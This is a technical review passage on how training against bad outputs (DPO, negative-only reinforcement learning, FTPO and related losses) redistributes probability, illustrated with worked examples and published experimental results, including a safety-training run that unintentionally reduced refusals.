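| Negative-only reinforcement, $p(1-p)$ | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens whose probability $p$ is already near zero. Reinforcement learning gives a sampled token the same push of $1-p$, but the model samples that token only with probability $p$. Once the model stops making a mistake, the mistake no longer appears in the training data. Reinforcement learning also hardly moves tokens that the model is nearly sure of, such as routine grammar and notation, even though they appear in wrong solutions. Unlikelihood would push these tokens the hardest.

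The task suits the method in other ways too. The checker is fairly dependable, which matters because a right answer labelled wrong would lose probability, with no positive examples to restore it. The model also had good alternatives to its wrong answers, since it solved 63% of the MATH problems on the first attempt and nearly 97% within 256 attempts, and a correct solution can take many forms. When a wrong step becomes less likely, much of its probability can go to steps that lead to a right answer. On a task where most of the model's other likely outputs are also bad, making one bad output less likely would mostly make other bad outputs more likely.

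The results depend heavily on what the model can already do. Zhu and colleagues trained a second model, Qwen3-4B, with its mode for reasoning at length before answering switched off. Training against wrong solutions raised its first-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with the mode on. Training on correct solutions alone gave no improvement.

Performance still dropped noticeably after hundreds of steps of negative-only training, so the pushes away from wrong solutions do not fade enough to make long training safe. Adding the correct solutions at a tenth of the weight prevented the drop and gave the best or nearly the best score in most columns of the table. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics, and only right-or-wrong rewards. A developer training against toxicity has more reason to keep the positive examples, because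 the classifier makes more mistakes and the model can replace one insult with another.

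## Where the removed probability goes

A model's next-token probabilities always sum to one, so lowering the probability of a bad token raises the probability of other tokens. A DPO pair includes only one acceptable reply to each prompt, and even that reply can end up less likely than before. The removed probability often goes to the token that was already most likely. In one safety experiment, it went to replies that complied with harmful requests.

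### Pushing down one token

The simplest case is gradient ascent on a single bad token $c$. Its log-probability, in terms of logits, is

$$\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

and the derivative with respect to the logit of any token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial z_v} = \mathbb{1}[v=c] - p_v$$

where $\mathbb{1}[v=c]$ equals 1 for the bad token and 0 for the others. Training steps in the opposite direction. With step size $\eta$, the bad token's logit falls by $\eta(1-p_c)$ and every other logit rises by $\eta\,p_v$, so likely tokens get a bigger rise than unlikely ones.

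Suppose that after "You are" a model gives "right" a probability of 0.60, "forgiven" 0.25, "kind" 0.14 and "stupid" 0.01. The developer takes one step of size 1, either against the rare insult or, if the model flatters its users by agreeing too often, against "right":

| Token | Before | After a step against "stupid" | After a step against "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.450 |
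| forgiven | 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.359 |
| kind | 0.14 | 0.102 | 0.180 |
| stupid | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

The step against the insult "stupid" lowers its probability by less than 0.008, because that probability was already very low. The same step raises the probability of "right" by 0.092, and more than nine-tenths of that gain comes from "forgiven" and "kind", both acceptable words. The step against "right" spreads its probability over the alternatives, including a little to "stupid".

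A token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average logit, weighted by probability. For small steps, this means that an untargeted token $v$ gains if

$$p_v + p_c > \sum_u p_u^2$$

The squared probabilities here sum to 0.442. When "stupid" is the target, a token needs a probability above 0.432 to gain, and only "right" meets that threshold. When "right" is the target, its probability of 0.60 exceeds the sum, so every other token gains. The same holds whenever the target is the most likely token, because the sum of squares can't exceed the largest probability.

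But a likely target doesn't stay likely. Repeating the step against "right" gives:

| Steps | right | forgiven | kind | stupid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.140 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.359 | 0.180 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.098 | 0.681 | 0.212 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.901 | 0.091 | 0.003 |

After five steps, "right" is unlikely, and lowering its probability further mostly raises that of "forgiven". "Kind" is now rarer than at the start, and the model has a new stock phrase. A developer who keeps training against "Elara" could similarly make the next most common name the new default. DPO and NPO reduce this risk because their gradient weights shrink as training goes on, and reinforcement learning reduces it because the model soon stops sampling the token.

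### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this flow of probability to the most likely output the squeezing effect. They proved that training a simple classifier against one option always lowers that option's probability and always raises the probability of the most likely other option. The remaining options generally lose probability, and they lose more if the model was confident or the penalized option was already unlikely.

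They then looked for the effect in language models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs from existing preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the likelihood of the positive, the negative, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text. All of these likelihoods fell. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely token at each position in each positive reply. The log-likelihood of this sequence of tokens rose from −113 to −63 nats within eight passes over the data.

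The model's top choices may not form a sensible reply, because it makes each one based on the preceding words of the positive reply, not on its own previous choices. A model that puts more and more probability on these choices can get stuck in a loop. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) includes a sample in which a model repeatedly thanks the user for using it. The effect is probably weaker in a run of ordinary length than after eight passes over the training data. Cai and colleagues made only one pass in their coding experiments.

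The squeezing effect is also a reason to prefer a model's own mistakes as negatives. A reply sampled from the current model consists mostly of tokens that are likely under that model, so lowering its probability resembles the step against "right". Text from another source may contain many tokens as unlikely as "stupid". Ren and Sutherland tested this by first fine-tuning a model on the negatives as well as the positives, which made the negatives likely before DPO began. During DPO, the other replies lost probability more slowly, and the likelihood of the top choices dropped sharply at the start. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the negatives had the same content in both runs and differed only in how likely they were.

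DPO's weighting gives little protection against unlikely negatives at the start of training, because every pair begins with the same weight. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, also attributes squeezing to "easy negatives" whose gradients DPO often fails to suppress.

Coding experiments by Cai and colleagues showed that gentler negatives don't always produce a better model. This may be because concentrating probability on the top choice helps when that choice is usually right.

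### What the positive changes

A contrastive loss also pushes a positive up. If the two tokens appear in the same context, the squeezing effect cancels out. A step against "stupid" changes each logit by $p_v - \mathbb{1}[v=\text{stupid}]$, and a step in favour of "forgiven" changes it by $\mathbb{1}[v=\text{forgiven}] - p_v$. The two $p_v$ terms cancel, so only the logits of "stupid" and "forgiven" change:

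| Token | Before | After both steps |
|---|---|---|
| right | 0.60 | 0.422 |
| forgiven | 0.25 | 0.477 |
| kind | 0.14 | 0.098 |
| stupid | 0.01 | 0.003 |

The leading token now loses probability, and it loses the same proportion as "kind", about 30%.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses this cancellation to argue that squeezing can't fully explain why positives often become less likely under DPO. Ren and Sutherland's proof assumes that the model's internal representation of the prompt stays fixed, and Razin and colleagues proved that under this assumption the positive never loses probability.

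Ren accepts that the effect cancels in this case but argues that it returns in longer replies. If the negative is "You are stupid" and the positive is "No problem", the two replies have the same context only at the first word. The push against "stupid" comes after "You are", where the positive provides no opposing push.

Ren tested this with a tiny model that has a vocabulary of 16 tokens and predicts each token from the one before it. Training on random positive sequences made the model's distributions flatter. Adding equally strong pushes against random negative sequences made them noticeably more peaked. Upward pushes raise many different tokens, whereas downward pushes all shift probability toward whichever token is already most likely. Real pairs share more context than random sequences do, so the test doesn't show how large the effect is in practice. It does suggest an advantage for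 pairs that are identical up to the fault, such as "You are stupid" and "You are forgiven".

### Likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement when the positive's likelihood falls while the loss improves. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the term as another name for the squeezing effect. Keeping the two terms separate is clearer because squeezing is only one possible cause of displacement.

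Displacement can occur even in very simple training. Razin and colleagues ran DPO on a single prompt at a time, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The positive and the negative were one token each. The table shows the positive's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Positive | Negative | Before | Lowest | Notable tokens that gained |
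|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | A variant of "No"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Variants of "No"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Variants of "Sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

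It does no harm when probability shifts from "Yes" to "yes", or to another variant of the same word that differs only in capitalisation or a leading space. The harmful shifts came from training on pairs of responses with similar meanings. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it say "Yes".

The explanation lies in how a model computes its logits. It represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, the vector $h$, and has a vector $W_v$ for each token in its vocabulary. The logit of a token is the inner product of the two, $z_v = W_v \cdot h$. Training on a pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_+ - W_-$, from the negative's vector towards the positive's. This changes the logit of every token in proportion to

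$$W_v \cdot (W_+ - W_-)$$

For illustration, suppose that the vectors for three words differ in a single number that measures how negative the word is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Let each word also have a fixed offset, so that "No" can start as the most likely. The direction from "Never" to "No" is 1 − 2 = −1, and going further the same way leads to "Yes". One step of size 1 gives:

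| Token | Change in logit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| No | −1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never | −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The log-odds of "No" over "Never" have risen by one nat, as intended, but "No" has lost more than a third of its probability to "Yes". The experiment with headings by Geng and colleagues overshot similarly. Real training also changes the token vectors, which pushes the probability of "No" back up. The positive token's probability falls only when the effect of moving $h$ outweighs this increase, which is more likely when the positive and negative tokens have similar vectors.

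For longer outputs, the similarity of the representations along the way matters too. Let $H_+$ be the sum of the vectors $h$ that the model computes before each token of the positive, and $H_-$ the same sum for the negative. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

$$\text{CHES} = H_+ \cdot H_- \;-\; H_+ \cdot H_+$$

If each vector had only two numbers and $H_+$ were $(3, 1)$, a similar negative with $H_- = (4, 1)$ would score 13 − 10 = 3, and a less similar one with $H_- = (1, 3)$ would score 6 − 10 = −4. According to the theory, a higher score means a larger fall in the positive's likelihood. The developer can compute the score before training by running the model once over the data.

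To test the score, they ranked the pairs in a public preference dataset by score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. Positives lost more likelihood in groups with higher scores, and gained likelihood in the lowest-scoring group. A second dataset gave similar results. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict which positives would lose likelihood.

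CHES has a length bias. Nearly all of a model's representations point in broadly similar directions, so a long negative adds many positive terms to the score. Razin and colleagues therefore averaged over tokens instead of summing for the safety experiment below.

### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two replies to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test set for refusals. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not, and refusals became the positives. When both replies had the same label, a reward model chose between them. After DPO on these pairs, both models refused far less often:

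| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on held-out prompts were similar. Llama went from refusing about three-quarters of the requests to refusing one-third, although refusal was the only goal of the training.

For over 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals. Training therefore often lowered the probability of one good refusal in favour of another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model gave similar results. Refusals also dropped when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of non-refusals. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower similarity scores, and training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal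 rate.

The models had written all of these replies themselves, so using a model's own outputs doesn't prevent displacement. A strict label function would have prevented most of the damage here, because it would never have used a refusal as the negative. But mistaken labels can bring the problem back by producing pairs in which both outputs are harmless.

Razin and colleagues don't claim that DPO usually has this effect, and developers have used it successfully on many chat models. But the loss fell in these runs as it should, so monitoring it would not have revealed the damage.

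### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that a similar coupling affects every loss that depends on a margin. Let $g_+$ be the gradient of the positive's log-likelihood and $g_-$ that of the negative's. One small DPO step changes the two log-likelihoods by approximately

$$\Delta \log P(y^+ \mid x) \approx C\,\bigl(\lVert g_+\rVert^2 - g_+ \cdot g_-\bigr)$$

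$$\Delta \log P(y^- \mid x) \approx C\,\bigl(g_+ \cdot g_- - \lVert g_-\rVert^2\bigr)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that includes the step size and the pair's weight. Each output's change depends on the other's gradient through the inner product $g_+ \cdot g_-$, which is large when the same changes to the model's weights would raise both likelihoods. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. Some example values show the possible outcomes, with changes in units of $C$:

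| $\lVert g_+\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_-\rVert^2$ | $g_+ \cdot g_-$ | Change in positive | Change in negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

The margin grows in every row, but the likelihoods of the good and bad outputs both fall in the second row and both rise in the third. Yuan and colleagues recorded both patterns in different runs on a dataset of summaries. The bad output often had the larger gradient, as in the second row.

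To find out which tokens cause the problem, they trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets and varied the wording of the labels. When the labels were "Positive" and "Negative", the correct label became more likely. When they were "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", it became less likely, and adding "based on my judgement" to both lowered its probability further.

The words after the point where the two replies differ cause the fall. Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after the correct label and 0.8 after the wrong one. Training pushes the word's logit up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 in the first context and down by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in the second. The model represents the two contexts almost identically, so each push affects both, and the net effect is to make "sentiment" less likely. This can happen at every later word the replies share.

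It therefore helps if the good and bad versions share the text before a fault, but it can do harm if they also share the text after it. If a program replaces only the name "Elara" near the start of a story, both versions share nearly all the text that follows. Shared text after the fault may also be why the minimal revisions that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested worked poorly with plain DPO. In ordinary preference data, where the two replies differ in many places, the similarity of internal representations seems to be a better guide than shared wording.

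Text shared by correct and wrong solutions also matters in reinforcement learning on fresh samples. Ren took 40 mathematics questions, had a model write eight solutions to each, and applied a single GRPO update. For most questions, the correct solutions gained less probability than they did when the update left out the wrong ones. Many wrong solutions contain correct steps. One listed the prime numbers below 30 correctly and then miscounted the odd ones, but GRPO lowered the probability of the whole solution, including the correct list. Ren doesn't recommend dropping wrong solutions altogether, because training against them also discourages real errors.

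### Following the whole run

These explanations mostly describe a single update, but training takes hundreds or thousands of updates, and each changes the probabilities that the next one starts from. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning, argues that earlier analyses miss this cumulative change, and instead tracks the probabilities of the most likely tokens throughout training.

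In their work on negative learning, Wang and colleagues ask whether pushing down bad outputs keeps moving probability to the same replacements over a whole run. Their method for comparing each stage of training with the final model's replies, already mentioned for DPO, is endpoint probing. At each checkpoint, they compute

$$\delta = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the negative log-likelihood of those final replies and $\mathcal{L}$ is the part of the loss under study. A positive $\delta$ means that a small step on this part would make the final replies more likely. In a check on DPO and PPO, the score tracked the actual effect of a step almost perfectly. Because gradients add up, the method can score the downward pushes on bad outputs separately from the upward pushes on good ones:

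| Training | Direction of the downward pushes |
|---|---|
| NPO | Towards the final replies at every checkpoint |
| DPO, prompts like those in training | No clear movement towards the final replies |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset | Away early in training, towards later |
| PPO | Away throughout |
| GRPO | Mostly away |

The theory fits NPO best, where there are no positive examples to interfere. Only lowering the probability of bad outputs kept moving the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models towards the same replies for all 70 steps.

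In DPO, the early downward pushes helped even though they worked against the final replies. Wang and colleagues conclude that they acted as a regulariser by limiting the upward pushes from the positive examples.

In PPO, the upward and downward pushes nearly cancelled in their effect on the final replies. The updates were not small, but they mostly changed other things. Wang and colleagues suggest that downward pushes in PPO and GRPO keep the model trying alternatives, though the scores can't show whether those alternatives were better.

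These results limit what the squeezing effect can explain, but they don't refute it. Endpoint probing measures whether an update leads towards where the run ended. An update can still squeeze probability onto the leading token even if later updates undo the change. PPO and GRPO also keep generating new replies to train on, so their targets move and a low score is partly expected.

Single-step theory has been better at identifying risky pairs than at predicting how the trained model will behave. CHES correctly ranked groups of pairs by how much likelihood their positives would lose over a whole run, and the prediction about longer shared endings also held up. But neither result shows which replies will replace the bad ones. Razin and colleagues derived a formula for how any given reply's likelihood changes, but the signs of some coefficients are hard to predict for replies outside the training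 pair. In their safety experiment, they could tell that the replacement was harmful because a judge sorted every reply into refusals and non-refusals. Open-ended writing has no such division, so the developer has to sample the trained model and read its replies to find out what replaced the bad ones.

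## Limiting the loss of fluency, diversity and general ability

Antislop provides the clearest measurements of what contrastive training damages. Paech and colleagues trained models against stock phrases from the models' own stories, comparing DPO with their own loss on the same pairs. Besides counting the phrases, they tested writing quality, vocabulary, general knowledge and arithmetic. Click had already shown a trade-off with fluency, but on fewer measures.

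### Training on one token at a time

The pairs come from the Antislop sampler, which backs up to the start of a banned phrase and tries another word. Each time this happens, the program saves the text up to that point, the first token of the banned phrase as the negative, and several alternatives as positives. If the story so far is "Once upon a time, Princess", the negative is "Elara" and the positives might be "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". An alternative only needs a high enough probability under the model, which in the published settings means at least 1% of the top token's.

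In these pairs, the positive and the negative share everything before the fault, and nothing comes after it. This avoids a problem with minimal edits, where text after the fault lowers both likelihoods together.

Paech and colleagues call their loss Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). Its first part compares the logit $z_r$ of the banned token with the logit $z_c$ of each alternative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log\bigl(1+e^{\,\gamma-\Delta_c}\bigr)}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad \Delta_c = z_c - z_r$$

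The target gap $\gamma$ was 2, which makes an alternative about 7.4 times as likely as the banned token. The weight $w_c$ is $(\gamma-\Delta_c)/\gamma$, limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose that partway through training, "Isolde" leads the banned token "Elara" by 2.5, "Nadia" leads it by 1 and "Freya" trails it by 2. Their weights are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the loss is 3.12. "Isolde" no longer affects the loss, which now acts mostly on "Freya". Once every alternative leads by at least 2, this part of the loss has no effect.

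The other two parts limit how far the logits move from those of the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}\max\bigl(|z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}|-\tau,\,0\bigr)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}\bigl(z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}\bigr)^2$$

$T$ contains the banned token and its alternatives, which can move by up to $\tau$ without penalty. $N$ contains the rest of the vocabulary, where any movement is penalized. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ plus a weighted sum of the two penalties.

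A KL penalty would be less suitable here than a penalty on the logits themselves. If "Elara" loses most of its probability, the probabilities of unrelated tokens have to change even when their logits don't, and a KL penalty would push those logits to compensate, whereas a logit penalty would not.

### What DPO and FTPO cost

Gemma-3-12B was trained against lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 phrases. The shortest list contained 1,000 single words, 500 two-word sequences and 500 three-word sequences. GPT-5 scored writing quality out of 100, and another model judge scored stories of about 30,000 tokens. General ability was measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The diversity score combines several measures of vocabulary and is scaled so that the model before this training scores 100.

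| Training | Phrases removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 0.590 | 0.888 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 0.559 | 0.876 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 0.565 | 0.880 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 0.592 | 0.889 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 0.541 | 0.847 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 | 0.549 | 0.861 |
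| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 0.571 | 0.864 |

With the longest phrase list, DPO and FTPO removed nearly the same share of phrases, but DPO lowered writing quality by 13 points and the model's diversity by a quarter, while FTPO barely lowered quality. The damage was worst in long stories, where repetition has time to build up.

With the shortest list, FTPO lowered the MMLU score by 3.1 points and the score for long stories by 3.8. DPO lowered both scores by more, but FTPO's drop in MMLU is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of it as maintaining or improving general performance. Surprisingly, the longest list did the least harm to general ability, perhaps because the model learned less of that list.

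Results for other models were mixed. With 1,000 phrases, FTPO removed 89% from Mistral-Small and slightly improved its writing. Llama-3.3-70B tended to break down into repetition, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, and FTPO then removed just 66%. Their results table has no DPO runs for either model, so the detailed comparison between the losses is based on Gemma.

DPO also did worse than it needed to because of its settings. DPO and FTPO training both stopped when the positive outranked the negative in 85% of pairs, but in a separate test DPO's writing quality began to drop sharply at about 40%. Raising DPO's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1.0 kept the loss of quality under 1%. With that setting, DPO removed 74.7% of a 1,000-phrase list, compared with 94.4% for FTPO, so it left more than four times as many stock phrases in the text.

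Paech and colleagues attribute DPO's damage to logits that keep moving away from the reference model for as long as training continues. The squeezing effect explains the damage poorly, because it should cancel when the positive and the negative follow the same text. They tested their explanation by weakening FTPO's safeguards one at a time. The last column below, calculated from their averages, shows how much the banned token's logit changed relative to the tokens outside the pair. The relative change matters because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

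| FTPO setting | Phrases removed | Writing quality | Relative change in banned token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty on the pair's logits | 56% | 69.7 | −1.6 |
| Default | 85% | 67.9 | −3.7 |
| No penalty on the pair's logits | 95% | 39.7 | −5.1 |
| No margin cut-off | 98% | 19.6 | −6.7 |

Without the cut-off, the model removed almost every stock phrase but ended up repeating single words. In the table, quality falls steadily as the banned token's logit falls. Four runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests that the last few percent of suppression caused most of the loss in quality, and a developer who tracked only the count of banned phrases would have chosen the worst model.

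FTPO works for stock phrases because a program can find where each one begins. But an insult may depend on a whole sentence, and a wrong solution may contain no single wrong token. To correct such faults, the developer has to train on whole outputs and use safeguards that work for that kind of training.

### Raising the positive directly

The formulas below are easier to compare in a common notation. Let $a_+$ be the change in the positive's log-likelihood since training began, and $a_-$ the change in the negative's. The DPO loss is then

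$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(a_+ - a_-)\bigr)$$

and nothing in it stops $a_+$ from falling. The simplest remedy adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the positive, often called NLL for negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log P(y^+ \mid x)$$

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that the added term can easily outweigh the DPO loss. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, DPO initially pushes the positive up with a weight of 0.05, while the added term does so with a weight of 1. DPO's weight then shrinks as the margin grows, but the added term's weight stays constant. In their analysis of a single pair, setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 or below did not fix DPO's faults, and setting it to 10 moved the model far from its reference.

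The best value of $\alpha$ also depends on whether the added term is a sum or an average over tokens. If it is an average, each token in a 200-token reply has a weight of $\alpha/200$. With $\alpha$ at 1, that is a tenth of DPO's initial weight.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its large language models, describes DPO with $\beta$ set to 0.1 and an added term meant to keep the log-probability of positives from falling. Pang and colleagues describe this term as similar to supervised fine-tuning. Meta also left special formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a reply, out of the DPO loss. Positive and negative replies both contain these tokens, so the loss would otherwise push their probability up and down at the same time.

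DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty that acts only when the positive has become less likely than it was at the start:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\,\bigl[a_+ - a_- - \lambda\max(0,\,-a_+)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Suppose the log-probability of the positive response has fallen by 5 nats and that of the negative by 25. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the DPO loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.127, which looks like successful training. With $\lambda$ at 5, the DPOP loss has risen to 0.974, which strongly pushes the model to restore the positive's probability. But if the negative falls by 100 nats, the DPOP loss drops below 0.001 even though the positive is still down 5 nats. Cho and colleagues also object that a model can still achieve a low loss by pushing the negative's probability towards zero.

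Both remedies can cost more than they save. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trained three models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the change in the average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
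|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7%, −2.80 | 21.7%, −3.25 | 9.0%, −1.58 |
| DPO plus likelihood term | 20.1%, +3.88 | 4.1%, +0.53 | 2.7%, −4.89 |
| DPOP | 18.2%, +0.81 | 15.9%, +1.38 | 4.4%, +1.28 |

The likelihood term protected Mistral's and Llama's general ability, but Llama's win rate collapsed. DPOP preserved general ability in all three models but never meaningfully improved their replies.

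The data probably contributed to Llama's collapse as much as the loss did. A likelihood term trains the model to imitate the positive examples, which in UltraFeedback come from other models. Geng and colleagues saw similar harm when they fine-tuned a Llama model on replies weaker than its own. The risk should be smaller when the positive examples are the model's own good outputs, although these experiments did not test that.

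Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine a likelihood term with two other safeguards. Their contrastive part stops once the positive leads by a fixed margin, and a further term keeps the negative's tokens from becoming too unlikely. They trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that a model judge marks out of 10:

| Model | Fine-tuning only | DPO | SLIME |
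|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.56 | 4.92 | 5.49 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.93 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.71 | 5.15 | 6.15 |

On Arena-Hard, SLIME scored above DPO for Qwen and Gemma and below it for Llama, but the margins of error overlapped for all three. The likelihood term evidently contributed the most, since removing it cut Gemma's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's, while removing any one of the other parts lowered it by 0.25 to 0.41 points. Afanasyev and Iov argue that SLIME preserves fluency, but they report only these two benchmarks and no measure of fluency or diversity. SLIME also has seven settings to tune.

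### Easing off negatives that are already unlikely

Once a bad output is rare, lowering its probability further does little good and can concentrate probability on the model's top choice. Several methods therefore push a bad output's probability down less strongly as it becomes less likely.

SLIME does this by setting a soft floor under the negative's tokens. For a token with probability $p_t$, the penalty is

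$$\Bigl[\log\bigl(1+e^{-\log p_t - \delta}\bigr)\Bigr]^{2.5}$$

With $\delta$ at its published value of 1.25, the penalty is 0.05 for a token with probability 0.8, 2.1 for a token at 0.1 and 76 for a token at 0.001. The penalty is meant to protect correct grammar and sound reasoning that happen to appear in a rejected reply, but it is counterproductive when the fault lies in only a word or two. In "You are stupid", training should make "stupid" very unlikely, but the penalty pushes its probability back up.

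Bounded-DPO, the method in *Rethinking DPO*, limits how much the negative can contribute to the loss. It replaces the negative's current probability with a mixture of the current and reference probabilities, so that the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\,\bigl[a_+ - \log(\lambda e^{a_-} + 1 - \lambda)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the inner logarithm can't go below −0.69, even if the negative's probability drops to zero. Once the logarithm reaches that limit, the loss can fall only if the positive becomes more likely. In training on a single pair, the bracket starts at zero, so the same limit keeps $a_+$ from falling below −0.69 if the loss never rises. The positive then keeps at least half of its original probability.

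The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to thousands of pairs, where the average loss can improve while some positives lose more probability. The limit also weakens training against the negative. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, once a negative is 100 times less likely than at the start, the gradient pushing it down is about 1% of DPO's, before counting the pair's overall weight. A hundredfold reduction may be enough for a short insult, but over a 200-token reply it averages only 0.02 nats per token.

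Gate-DPO bases the reduction on how unlikely the negative is now, rather than how far it has fallen. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply $a_-$ by a gate $g$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gate}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[a_+ - g\,a_-]\bigr), \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-50(s-0.10)}}$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the negative's token probabilities, which equals one divided by its perplexity:

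| Perplexity of the negative | $s$ | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Training treats the gate $g$ as a constant at each step, so the model can't lower the loss by changing $g$. The gate also keeps the margin inside the brackets small, so the pair's weight stays high and training on it continues raising the positive's probability.

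The version of the gate that uses the average would rarely affect a model's own long outputs. The wrong programs that Cai and colleagues sampled from their 14-billion-parameter model had an average log-probability of −0.09 nats per token, a perplexity of about 1.1. The total log-probability of a 240-token program of this kind would have to fall by more than 500 nats before the gate fell to one half. A second version of the gate responds to the least likely tenth of the tokens, whose low probabilities an average can hide, and reduces the pressure by at most 56%.

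Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on a public dataset of chat replies and compared several methods. Two of the alternatives aim at fixed targets: IPO penalises the squared distance from a target margin, and Cal-DPO adds a term that ties each reply's change in likelihood to a set value. The changes are in nats:

| Method | Growth of margin | Positive | Unrelated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
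| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, average | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | 8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

Under DPO, the positive and the unrelated replies both became much less likely. Gate-DPO reversed this drop for the positive and nearly eliminated it for the unrelated replies. It also lowered the negative's log-probability less, by 7.3 nats with the average gate compared with 26.4 under DPO, though a drop of 7.3 nats still makes the negative about 1,500 times less likely. Cal-DPO did almost as well without a gate, so the improvement may come largely from limiting how far the margin can grow. The results of removing FTPO's cut-off also fit this explanation.

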